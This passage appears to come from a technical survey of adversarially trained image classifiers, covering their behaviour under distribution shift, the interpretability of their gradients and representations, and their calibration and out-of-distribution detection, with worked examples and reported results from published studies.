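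An attacker with an l_2 budget ε can move a linear model's output by up to ε times the length of its weight vector. That length is 1 for the weights (1, 0) but only about 0.71 for (½, ½). With ε = 0.5, the average squared error under attack is 0.25 for the first model and about 0.16 for the second, so adversarial training favours splitting the weight. This raises the error on clean training data only slightly, from 0 to 0.0025. But if the spurious feature is unrelated to the core feature in new data, the second model's error jumps to 0.5, while the first model's stays at 0.

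Whether splitting the weight helps depends on the norm. Under an l_∞ budget, the attacker's effect is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 for both models, so splitting the weight brings no advantage. But if the spurious feature varies on twice the scale, half the weight produces the same output, so relying on that feature halves the attacker's effect. Moayeri and colleagues accordingly found that l_1 and l_2 training increase reliance on spurious features in this setting, while l_∞ training does so only when the spurious features have the larger scale.

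The same reasoning suggests that adversarial training should help when the spurious cue is faint. A network that recognises a disease from a scanner's slight noise pattern would lose that cue under adversarial training, because a small perturbation can reverse it, whereas a background that fills half the picture is much harder to reverse. This difference may explain some of the disagreement in the literature. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) cites several studies in which adversarial training helped with shifted data, including changes in how cues relate to labels, and its title claims a similar benefit for sound recordings.

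### New tasks

In transfer learning, engineers take a network trained on a large dataset, usually ImageNet, and adapt it to a task with less data. They either train a new final layer on the network's existing features or continue training the whole network. More accurate ImageNet networks usually transfer better, so one would expect robust networks, which are usually less accurate, to transfer worse.

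In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman and colleagues found that robust networks matched or beat ordinary ones on 12 classification tasks, as well as on object detection and segmentation (marking out each object in a picture), despite their lower ImageNet accuracy. They suggested that accuracy and robustness each help transfer. If so, a moderately robust network could transfer better than both an ordinary network and a very robust one.

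This is good evidence that adversarial training can produce more reusable features. It doesn't show that robust networks handle unfamiliar data better without labelled examples of the new task, because every network in the comparison received them.

### Vision-language encoders

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions, shows that a model can handle natural shifts well with almost no adversarial robustness. It can take on a new classification task without training examples for that task by picking the written class name that best matches each picture, which researchers call zero-shot classification. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that a medium-sized CLIP model classifies 68.4% of ImageNet and 77.6% of ImageNet-R correctly, but that both figures fall to practically zero under attack. Its average accuracy on eight other datasets falls from 64.9% to 0.13%.

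Efforts to make CLIP adversarially robust have often damaged its ability to cope with shifted data. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) examined TeCoA and FARE, two methods that fine-tune CLIP on adversarial versions of ImageNet images. The resulting models seemed to do fine on ImageNet but lost about 50 and 45 percentage points on ImageNet-A.

Some of that damage probably comes from fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet without any attacks raised its accuracy on ImageNet to 81.3%, but lowered it from 77.6% to 65.6% on ImageNet-R and from 50.1% to 36.6% on ImageNet-A. One can't simply subtract these losses from those of TeCoA and FARE, because the models and training details differ. Still, TeCoA and FARE lost 45 to 50 points, far more than the 13.5 lost here on ImageNet-A, so training on attacks probably caused much of the damage.

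*Double Visual Defense* attributes the problem to a lack of variety in the fine-tuning data. Its own model, ΔCLIP, was trained adversarially from the start on a large and varied set of images. On unmodified images, ΔCLIP matched or beat ordinary CLIP models across a wide range of zero-shot tests. This is the strongest sign so far that a robust model need not handle unfamiliar images worse. However, OpenAI trained CLIP on a private dataset, so the two models differ in their data as well as their training method, and the result isn't evidence that robustness improves zero-shot accuracy. Salman's finding about transfer may well hold for encoders like ΔCLIP, but TeCoA and FARE show that it doesn't extend to every robust model used without further training.

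## Whether robust models are easier to interpret

People who rely on a model's answer often want to know what in the picture produced it. Adversarial training discourages a model from using patterns too faint to see, so a robust model's answers should be easier to explain. Mangal and colleagues list better interpretability among the side benefits of norm-bounded robustness. Explanations of robust models do look better, but an explanation that looks right can still misdescribe the model.

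### Gradients as pictures

The simplest way to explain an image classifier's answer is to compute the input gradient, which gives the rate at which a class score, or the loss, changes with each pixel value. A saliency map displays the sizes of these rates as an image, brightest where small changes have the most effect.

These maps show how sensitive the score is to each pixel, which can differ from how much that pixel contributed to the score. The classifier that uses only average brightness has the same gradient at every pixel, so its map is a uniform grey square. The map for the corner-pixel classifier is a single dot. Both maps describe their classifiers exactly, although neither looks like an animal.

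For an ordinary network, a map of the loss gradient at each pixel usually looks like random noise. Tsipras and colleagues plotted these gradients for ordinary and adversarially trained networks, using images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet. They clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest, but did no smoothing. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features of the objects. Researchers now call such gradients perceptually aligned.

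Like adversarial training, penalising the size of the gradient can make a network easier to interpret, according to Khan and colleagues' account of a 2018 study by Ross and Doshi-Velez. People rated the penalised network's mistakes as more plausible than those of other defended models.

Tsipras's group also ran PGD with much larger budgets than the networks had trained on. With a robust network, the result often looked like a picture of another class, while an ordinary network yielded a noisy copy of the original. This is also some evidence that the robust networks didn't resist attacks just by having gradients that were useless to attackers, since following the gradients changed what the picture appeared to show. But the evidence consisted of example pictures, and the group called its gradient experiments "only exploratory".

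### Making images with a classifier

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested what information about an image survives inside a network. They used ResNet-50, whose second-to-last layer reduces an image x to a list of 2,048 numbers, its representation R(x). Starting from a source image x₁, they searched for a change that would give it the representation of an unrelated target image x₂:

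$$\min_{\delta}\;\big\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\big\|_2$$

This is called representation inversion. The objective does not reward realistic images. With an ordinary network, the final image still looked like the source, although its representation nearly matched the target's. With a robust network, the final image looked like the target, with the same main features but different details. This also worked when the search started from random noise, and when the target image came from a class the network had never trained on.

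When Engstrom and colleagues limited the size of the change, they could still match the target's representation closely in the ordinary network. In the robust network, they could do so only when the limit was much larger than the one used in training. Adversarial training had therefore affected how the network responded to changes much larger than those used in training.

They also maximised single entries of the representation. In robust networks, maximising an entry tended to produce the same recognisable feature, such as stripes, from any starting image. The test images that most strongly activated the entry showed that feature too. Researchers who try this on ordinary networks usually have to add rules that favour natural-looking images, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result comes from the network. Robust networks need no such rules, which makes them easier to study this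 way.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019), the same group used robust classifiers to generate new images. To make an image of class y, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training images of that class, drew a blurry random starting image x₀ from it, and ran PGD to find

$$x=\arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(x',y)$$

A targeted attack with a large budget on an ImageNet classifier produced recognisable pictures of the chosen class, although the classifier was only 45% accurate.

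On ImageNet, these images had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. The score rewards images that another classifier labels confidently, as long as the labels vary across the set. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between models and so tend to produce confident labels. BigGAN did better on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, scoring 7.4 to their 36.0 (lower is better). It also had the higher Inception Score on CIFAR-10, 9.22 to 7.5. The robust classifier had evidently learned what the classes look like, but it wasn't a competitive generator.

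The same method could fill in missing parts of a picture, turn sketches into realistic images and sharpen small ones. Its sharpening was only slightly better than standard interpolation, with a squared error roughly 5% lower.

When the group tried to turn horses into zebras with a classifier trained against l_∞ changes, they failed, but the generated images showed that the classifier had relied on backgrounds instead of the animals. A good explanation should reveal this kind of flaw.

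Later work used these gradients to generate images. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many steps, and a classifier's gradient can push each step towards a chosen class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports better images when the classifier is robust. *MAGIC* (2022) generates images from a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained on adversarial perturbations small enough to keep its accuracy high.

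### Why the gradients look meaningful

Robustness can turn a linear classifier's gradient towards visible differences. In the Gaussian problem used earlier to illustrate adversarial training as a prior, the ordinary classifier gives most of its weight to the fainter direction, so its gradient is about 84 degrees from the line joining the class means, compared with about 41 degrees for the robust classifier. Following the robust classifier's gradient therefore moves an input much more directly towards a typical member of the other class.

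Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, linked the appearance of the gradient to the distance from the decision boundary. They measured alignment by comparing the gradient of the winning class's score f with the image itself:

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x\cdot\nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}$$

For a linear classifier with two classes and score w·x, the gradient is w, so α(x) is |w·x|/‖w‖. This is the l_2 distance from x to the decision boundary, so a more robust linear classifier is always better aligned.

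The link is looser in neural networks. A ReLU network is linear only within patches of its input space, where its score has the form g·x + b. The constant b affects the distance to the boundary but not the alignment. The boundary may also lie in another patch, where the gradient is different. With more than two classes, the distance depends on the difference between two scores, while the map usually shows the gradient of only one. When Etmann and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on local slope, alignment generally rose with robustness, but the networks' non-linearity weakened the relation.

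Their measure, α, is also a crude proxy for what people find meaningful. For a given image, α is highest when the gradient is an exact copy of the image, including the background. Such a map would look excellent but would not show which parts of the image mattered.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) gave a different explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Natural photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and researchers picture this part as a curved surface called the data manifold. Moving along the surface turns one plausible photograph into another, while moving off it adds something like static. At any photograph, the gradient has a part g_on along the surface and a part g_off at right angles to it. To first order, an l_2 change of size ε can alter the output by at most ε‖g_on‖ if the change is along the surface and ε‖g_off‖ if it is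 at right angles to the surface.

If the network is ten times less sensitive off the surface than along it, the whole gradient is within about six degrees of the surface. Adding the gradient to a photograph then changes it in a way that photographs differ from one another, so the change looks meaningful. A classifier must be sensitive to the changes along the surface that distinguish the classes, but it doesn't need any sensitivity off the surface. Srinivas and colleagues proved that the best possible classifier is less sensitive off the surface than along it. They found the same pattern in networks trained with PGD, gradient penalties and randomised smoothing. The stronger the pattern was in a network, the more its gradients resembled those of a generative model, which they used as a standard for perceptual alignment.

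Their account also predicts that a larger budget can make gradients worse. They describe three regimes:

- With weak robustness, the network is still sensitive off the surface and its gradients look noisy.
- With "Bayes-aligned" robustness, training has removed most of that sensitivity but kept the differences between classes.
- With excessive robustness, the network also loses sensitivity along the surface, which harms both accuracy and alignment.

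The model at the top of a robustness leaderboard may therefore not have the clearest gradients, just as it may not perform best on corrupted images.

The theory is more convincing than earlier accounts because it applies to several training methods and explains why alignment should eventually fall. *MAGIC* notes that Kim and colleagues had already conjectured that adversarial training brings gradients closer to the image manifold, while others thought it made networks learn more high-level features. Both could be true, but the first doesn't guarantee the second. Changing a photograph along the manifold keeps it plausible, but the change could be to the background.

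### Training for aligned gradients

*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) tests whether aligned gradients make a network robust, the converse of the claim that robust networks have aligned gradients. Ganz and colleagues trained classifiers on unattacked images with an extra penalty on the angle between the gradient of each class score and a target direction for that class. Some targets simply pointed from the image to the average image of the class, while others came from a diffusion model. The resulting networks were substantially robust despite never training on adversarial examples. Adding the penalty to existing adversarial training methods also improved robustness.

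The question in their title, however, is whether aligned gradients imply robustness, and in general aligned score gradients don't. If we add the same function, (c/2)‖x‖², to all the class scores of any fragile network, its predictions and adversarial examples stay the same, because the class probabilities depend only on differences between scores. But each score's gradient gains the term cx, a multiple of the image. When c is large, the saliency maps look like the image and Etmann's alignment is close to its maximum, even though the network is as fragile as before.

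The targets used by Ganz's group point towards different classes, so a shared function can't match all of them exactly. The group's result shows that teaching a network which direction leads to each class can make it robust, but not that a network is robust because its maps look good. The shared-function trick also leaves the gradient of the loss unchanged, so it can't explain the pictures that Tsipras's group published.

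### Looking meaningful and being faithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model's answer depends on. Mangal and colleagues describe a classifier that labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. A faithful explanation would highlight the ball, while one that highlighted the cat's face would look more sensible but hide the fault.

People tend to judge maps by whether they highlight what a person would look at, which favours the second map. Engstrom and colleagues note that explanations designed to look appealing have often had little to do with the model or its data. Testing whether a map is faithful to the model therefore requires a measure other than appearance.

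Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) proposed one, called DiffROAR, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the model under test at every image, and rank the image's pixels by the size of their gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of each image's pixels, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Blank out the rest.
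3. Train a new network on each copy and subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

If large gradients mark the pixels that identify the class, the difference should be clearly positive. On four image datasets, gradients from robust networks passed this test, while those from ordinary networks often failed it badly.

DiffROAR measures whether the highlighted pixels are useful to a new network, which doesn't establish that the original network used them. Shah and colleagues therefore also built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the informative part of each image is known in advance. Each image contains a handwritten digit in one block and an uninformative pattern in the other, in random order, so an accurate classifier has to use the digit. Ordinary networks still had large gradients in both blocks, while robust networks' gradients were mostly confined to the digit. Shah and colleagues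 proved that ordinary networks also fail this way in a simplified setting with one hidden layer.

This is the best evidence that robust networks' gradients are more faithful as well as more attractive. The ordinary network's gradient correctly shows that small changes to the useless block would alter the scores, which an attacker could exploit. But it is a mistake to read that sensitivity as an account of how the network recognises digits. In a robust network, what the scores are sensitive to is closer to what the network uses to recognise digits, so reading the gradient map this way is safer.

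### Texture and shape

Ordinary image networks rely heavily on texture, such as the pattern of an animal's fur, whereas people rely more on shape. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether adversarial training changes this. They compared saliency maps, then altered test images to destroy either texture or shape while keeping most of the other. Redrawing a photograph in the style of a painting changes its textures but keeps its outlines. Pushing pixel values towards their extremes also removes texture and keeps edges. Cutting a picture into square patches and shuffling them destroys shape but keeps most of the texture.

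The robust networks coped better than the ordinary ones when texture was missing, and worse when shape was missing. This comparison measures behaviour directly, so it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of a map. The result also fits Yin and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to fine detail and more sensitive to broad patterns.

A network that relies on shape is more like a person in that respect, but the shape may not belong to the object. The same training made the networks in Moayeri's study rely more on backgrounds, and a skyline or a row of trees is also a large, visible shape. An explanation of such a network may be easy to understand and still show that the network is using the wrong cue.

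### Inputs that a network can't tell apart

ResNet-50 reduces the 150,528 values of a full-size colour image to a representation of 2,048 values. To first order, an image can therefore change in at least 148,480 independent directions without changing its representation. Every network that compresses images in this way gives many different images nearly the same representation. If its representations matched human perception, people would also find those images alike.

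Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an artificial input whose activations at some stage of a network match those of a natural image or sound. The researchers started from noise and adjusted it until the activations matched, then asked people what they saw or heard. This procedure is nearly the same as Engstrom's inversion, except that participants judged the results.

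Metamers from the late stages of leading vision and hearing models were often completely unrecognisable to people, although the models classified them the same way as the natural inputs. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable, which supports Engstrom's finding, but they were still clearly less recognisable than natural images. A network's robustness didn't reliably predict how recognisable its metamers were. Other networks often failed to recognise a model's metamers too, which suggests that each model ignores some differences that the task doesn't require it to ignore.

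Metamers, like Tramèr's invariance-based examples, reveal cases where a network gives the same answer even though the picture has changed completely. Adversarial training does not directly address this fault. Even a recognisable inversion gives limited reassurance, because a gradient search finds only one of the many images that share a representation, and others may be unrecognisable.

### Prototypes and sparse features

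A prototype classifier stores one or more example images for each class and gives a new image the label of the closest example, so a user can look at the example behind each answer. Khan and colleagues combined this method with networks they had made smoother through Lipschitz training. Their classifier stores one prototype image per class but measures distances between embeddings.

Khan and colleagues argue that a model should change its answer only when the image has changed enough to change a person's answer. On MNIST, their combined model came close to this, since it mostly failed when the digits had become hard to read. Lipschitz training raised the average l_2 change needed to alter the prototype classifier's answer from 1.57 to 2.93. On CIFAR-10, the figure was 0.194 with or without Lipschitz training. Spread evenly over the image, that is less than one step per value on the 255-step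 pixel scale, too small for anyone to notice. They conclude that the improvement on colour images is too small to fully support their argument about interpretability.

One reason may be that the training constraint didn't hold. On CIFAR-10, 95% of the sampled pairs of nearby images violated it, compared with 25% on MNIST. Enforcing it more strictly reduced clean accuracy, and on a small set of ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell from 76% at the weakest setting to 31% at the strictest.

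The prototypes may also be less transparent than they look. Training adjusts their pixels using gradients that pass through the network. Engstrom's experiments showed that a barely visible change to an image can greatly change how an ordinary network represents it, so a prototype might still look like a cat while its embedding no longer resembles a typical cat's. A smoother network reduces this risk. Khan and colleagues didn't test whether the prototypes helped people predict or correct the model's answers.

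The sparse autoencoders that Gorton and Lewis trained on robust and ordinary networks had lower reconstruction errors on the more robust ones, whether they could use 8, 16 or 32 features at a time. If the lower errors mean that robust networks have less superposition, as Gorton and Lewis believe, a single neuron in them could correspond to a single concept. That would explain why Engstrom's group found recognisable features by maximising one entry of the representation at a time.

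The researchers say they have no other hypothesis for the lower errors, but a robust network that ignores fine detail may have activations that vary in fewer directions. Such activations would be easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlapped. The researchers standardised the activations, which removes differences in scale but not correlations between neurons.

A low reconstruction error also doesn't mean that people can understand the features, since an autoencoder could reconstruct a layer perfectly from features that nobody can name. To test whether people understand them, researchers could show people the images that activate each feature, ask them to describe the feature, and check whether their descriptions predict its response to new images. Comparing the results for robust and ordinary networks would measure interpretability more directly than reconstruction error does.

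## Whether robust models are better calibrated

People can also check how confident a model is before they act on its answer. An image classifier converts its class scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the highest of these is its confidence. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence.

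Ordinary networks can give wrong answers with almost complete confidence when attacked, as Goodfellow's one-step method showed on MNIST. Robust models are usually less confident, but that improves calibration only if they would otherwise have been overconfident.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort a model's n predictions into M bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

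$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\big|$$

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m. If a bin holds 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 75 of them are right, its gap is 15 points. If the test set has 1,000 images, this bin adds 1.5 points to the ECE.

Guo and colleagues found that modern networks tend to be overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. In one CIFAR-100 network, this late stage of training cut the test error from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities less accurate.

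A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. A model that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the errors. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones, often with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so assigning confidence at random gives 0.5.

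### Less confident or better calibrated

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same architectures, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The robust models were consistently less confident when they were wrong. The paper reports that their mean expected calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 0.19 on clean images, compared with 0.67 for ordinary networks, 0.27 compared with 0.68 under PGD, and 0.21 compared with 0.66 under Square Attack.

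The clean figure for ordinary networks is too large to be a standard ECE. These networks are about 95% accurate, so overconfidence can add at most 5 points. Underconfidence can add at most the average gap between their confidence and 100%, which is small because they are so confident.

*RobustBench* also measured calibration on clean CIFAR-10 images and found the opposite. Its l_∞ robust models had an average ECE of 21%, and one reached 70%, compared with 4% for the ordinary network. The two studies nearly agree about robust models but disagree about ordinary ones. Most of the robust models in *RobustBench* were underconfident.

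One likely reason is that adversarial training fits a network's confidence to perturbed images, which are harder than clean ones. Suppose a network is right 55% of the time under attack and 85% on clean images. If its average confidence on clean images is 65%, that confidence is 20 points too low.

Grabinski's measure of overconfidence, the average confidence on wrong answers, doesn't penalise this. It also gives a poor score to some perfectly calibrated models. For example, a model that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an overconfidence of 0.9 by this measure. Grabinski and colleagues conclude that robust models are less overconfident but not better calibrated in general.

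Their ranking results are more favourable to robust models under attack. One ordinary wide network had an AUC of 0.93 on clean images but only 0.28 under PGD, where its wrong answers usually had higher confidence than its correct ones. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture scored 0.88 on clean images and 0.96 under PGD. On average across all the CIFAR models, robust and ordinary models ranked their answers about equally well on clean images. On corrupted images the robust models tended to do better, except when the corruption changed the colours or contrast, as fog does.

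Whether robust networks appear better calibrated can depend on which ordinary networks they are compared with. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reproduced the robust networks' advantage with models similar to some of Grabinski's. The ordinary networks had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.27, and the robust ones 0.09. But another group of ordinary networks in the same paper averaged 0.04. Across a broad and varied set of models, the paper found that adversarial training made calibration worse.

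### After temperature scaling

If a model's confidence is too high or too low overall, engineers can correct it after training with temperature scaling. This method divides every class score by the same positive number, T, before converting the scores into probabilities. Engineers choose T using held-out data. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it.

With two classes, 90% confidence means odds of 9 to 1. Setting T to 2 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or 75%. That would exactly correct the bin in the earlier example. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the model's answers and its true robust accuracy stay the same.

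*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that temperature scaling also makes comparisons between models fairer, because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends. If a robust model's calibration advantage disappears after scaling, the defender could have got the same benefit by applying temperature scaling to an ordinary network, with very little extra work.

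RobustBench found that robust models were not generally better calibrated than an ordinary network on clean images. Temperature scaling greatly narrowed the gap, but the ordinary network usually remained better calibrated. One l_2 model had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the ordinary network before scaling (1.41% against 3.71%), and a different l_2 model did after scaling (1.00% against 1.11%).

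The evidence is better for corrupted images and small perturbation budgets. Kireev and colleagues measured an ECE on CIFAR-10-C of 16.6% with ordinary training, 10.8% with l_∞ adversarial training, and 9.9% with their variant that also perturbs the network's activations. Temperature scaling improved all the models' calibration without changing the ranking of the methods.

Their CIFAR-10 models were all overconfident, with the best T mostly between 1.2 and 1.5, whereas most RobustBench models needed a T below 1. Mild adversarial training may therefore bring confidence down towards the right level, while training at the usual leaderboard budget lowers it too far.

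Temperature can also affect how robust a model appears. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that extremely high or low confidence can make attacks fail without making a model robust, as in the networks whose gradients vanished in Croce and Hein's tests. Ordinary temperature scaling made the attacks work again on overconfident models, but for underconfident ones the attacker had to search for a suitable temperature.

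### Images that are easy to attack

A single temperature can't calibrate a model that is far too confident on some images and about right on others. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* that adversarial attacks can help distinguish the two kinds of image.

For each test image, one study searched for the smallest l_2 perturbation that changed an ordinary network's answer. It then ranked the images by perturbation size and split them into ten equal groups. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the network was most overconfident on the images that were easiest to attack, and its expected calibration error was close to zero on the hardest. The general trend was the same on ImageNet, except that the network was relatively well calibrated on the very easiest images to attack.

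This result compares images given to one network, so it doesn't imply that making the network robust would improve its calibration. Qin and colleagues used the result in a training method called AR-AdaLS. It builds on label smoothing, which trains a network to give the correct class a probability slightly below 100%. With ten classes and a smoothing level of 0.1, the target is 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others.

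AR-AdaLS gives each group of training images its own target. After every pass through the data, it compares the network's confidence with its accuracy on held-out images that are similarly easy to attack. If confidence is too high, the method lowers the group's target:

$$t_r\leftarrow t_r-\alpha\,(\mathrm{conf}_r-\mathrm{acc}_r)$$

Here t_r is the target probability for the correct class in group r, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The network trains only on unperturbed images, and the attacks are used only to sort those images into groups. The table shows ECE on clean test images.

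| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49% | 6.11% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80% | 4.26% |
| Label smoothing | 1.07% | 2.76% |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 2.37% | 7.95% |
| AR-AdaLS | 0.64% | 2.27% |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.90% | 2.21% |

The fourth method trains on adversarial examples but lowers the confidence in their labels. It barely improved calibration on CIFAR-10 and made it worse on CIFAR-100.

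AR-AdaLS also reduced ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 16.7% to 6.4%, about the same ECE as averaging the predictions of five ordinary networks. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, its ECE was only slightly lower than that of temperature scaling (13.2% against 14.0%), and a version that saved computation by generating the attacks only once did slightly worse than temperature scaling. Knowing which images are easy to attack is therefore useful for calibration, but the gain over simpler corrections varies.

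### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier should also be unsure about inputs unlike anything it has seen. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks fail this requirement. As almost any input is multiplied by a growing number, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100%.

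A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each, so an input multiplied by a growing factor α eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gap between the highest class score and the others grows in proportion to α. With two classes, if the gap grows by 0.5 for each unit of α, confidence is about 99.3% when α is 10 and 99.995% when α is 20.

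Temperature scaling can't prevent this. With T set to 2, α just has to be twice as large to reach the same confidence. The theorem requires only the mild condition that no two classes have identical weights within a patch. It holds regardless of how the network was trained, so it also covers adversarially trained ReLU networks.

Pixel values have a limited range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to valid images. Still, ordinary networks were very confident about many meaningless ones. Hein and colleagues' remedy, ACET, resembles adversarial training but searches around noise images z instead of photographs:

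$$\min_\theta\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\max_k\,\log p_k(u)\Big]$$

Here p_k(u) is the network's probability for class k, and λ is the weight of the second term. PGD searches near the noise for the image u on which the network is most confident, and training then lowers that confidence. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

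| Test images | Ordinary training | Training on plain noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

ACET didn't increase the error on CIFAR-10. The worst-case search mattered, because a network trained on plain noise still assigned almost full confidence to slightly altered noise. But ACET didn't help on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10's but show other classes. A deployed classifier is more likely to be given unfamiliar photographs like these than noise.

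### Whether adversarial training helps to detect unfamiliar inputs

The simplest detector of unfamiliar inputs flags any image on which the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. Ordinary adversarial training tends to make such detectors worse. RobustBench tested its CIFAR-10 models with CIFAR-100, SVHN and pictures of textures as the unfamiliar images. Various l_∞ models did worse than the normally trained network, while l_2 models generally did about as well.

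*A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020) also found that l_∞ adversarial training at the usual perturbation budget severely damaged the detection of unfamiliar images. The robust network's representations of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped considerably. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) tested eight l_2 robust ImageNet networks and found that adversarial training with a small budget had little effect on detection performance, while training with a large budget sharply reduced it.

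An attacker can also start from an unfamiliar image and alter it until the classifier assigns it a chosen class. According to *Better the Devil you Know* (2019), adversarially trained models are much less robust to these attacks than to attacks that start from familiar images. Adversarial training trains a network to keep its answer stable around the training images, but not to be unsure about other images.

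*HALO* (2025) illustrates this with a two-dimensional task in which perfect classification and perfect detection are both possible under attack. Adversarial training for classification alone didn't produce robust detection, and the paper argues that the network also has to train against attacks on unfamiliar data. RobustBench's results fit this, since one model trained explicitly for worst-case detection did better than the ordinary network.

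### Studies of calibration under attack and shift

Robust accuracy counts only changes in the predicted label, so an attacker can distort the model's confidence without affecting this measure. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, 2024) describes attacks that raise or lower confidence while leaving every label unchanged. This would matter in a hospital that sends only a model's low-confidence diagnoses to a doctor. Both existing defences and new ones designed for these attacks had significant limitations.

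Recent work mostly suggests that adversarial training alone doesn't fix poor calibration. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) compared many adversarial training methods and found that several raised robust accuracy but made confidence a worse guide to which answers were wrong. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), an adversarially trained model withstood standard attacks but was poorly calibrated, and attacks aimed at its uncertainty exploited this.

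Both *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* and *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) propose training for reliable uncertainty estimates as well as robustness. The CLIP method had higher robust accuracy than existing methods under AutoAttack at 2/255, and a lower expected calibration error (ECE). This suggests that a network can be both robust and well calibrated, although it has to be trained for both.

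Certificates can also cover confidence. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) combines a proof that the label stays the same with upper and lower bounds on the confidence, and uses them to bound how much an attacker can worsen calibration. *CalCErt* (2026) extends this idea to medical images, with separate bounds for each confidence bin, and works on existing models without retraining.

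For shifted data, methods aimed at the shift look more promising than ordinary adversarial training. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) used a model that generates realistic snow and rain to train networks to read traffic signs. These networks were more accurate and better calibrated in bad weather than adversarially trained ones, though their expected calibration error was still about 20% in the worst conditions. The study used one dataset and a small network. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) filters fine detail out of images, without adversarial training, and reports a 40% reduction in calibration error on a medical dataset.

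The ordinary models used for comparison have also changed. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current models stay calibrated under shift much better than older ones, and that their ECE can be lower on shifted data than on ordinary test data. An underconfident model's ECE can fall simply because its accuracy drops closer to its confidence. If its confidence stays at 65% while its accuracy falls from 85% to 70%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5. The same could happen with robust models, so a low ECE on shifted data is convincing only if the model was also well calibrated before the shift.
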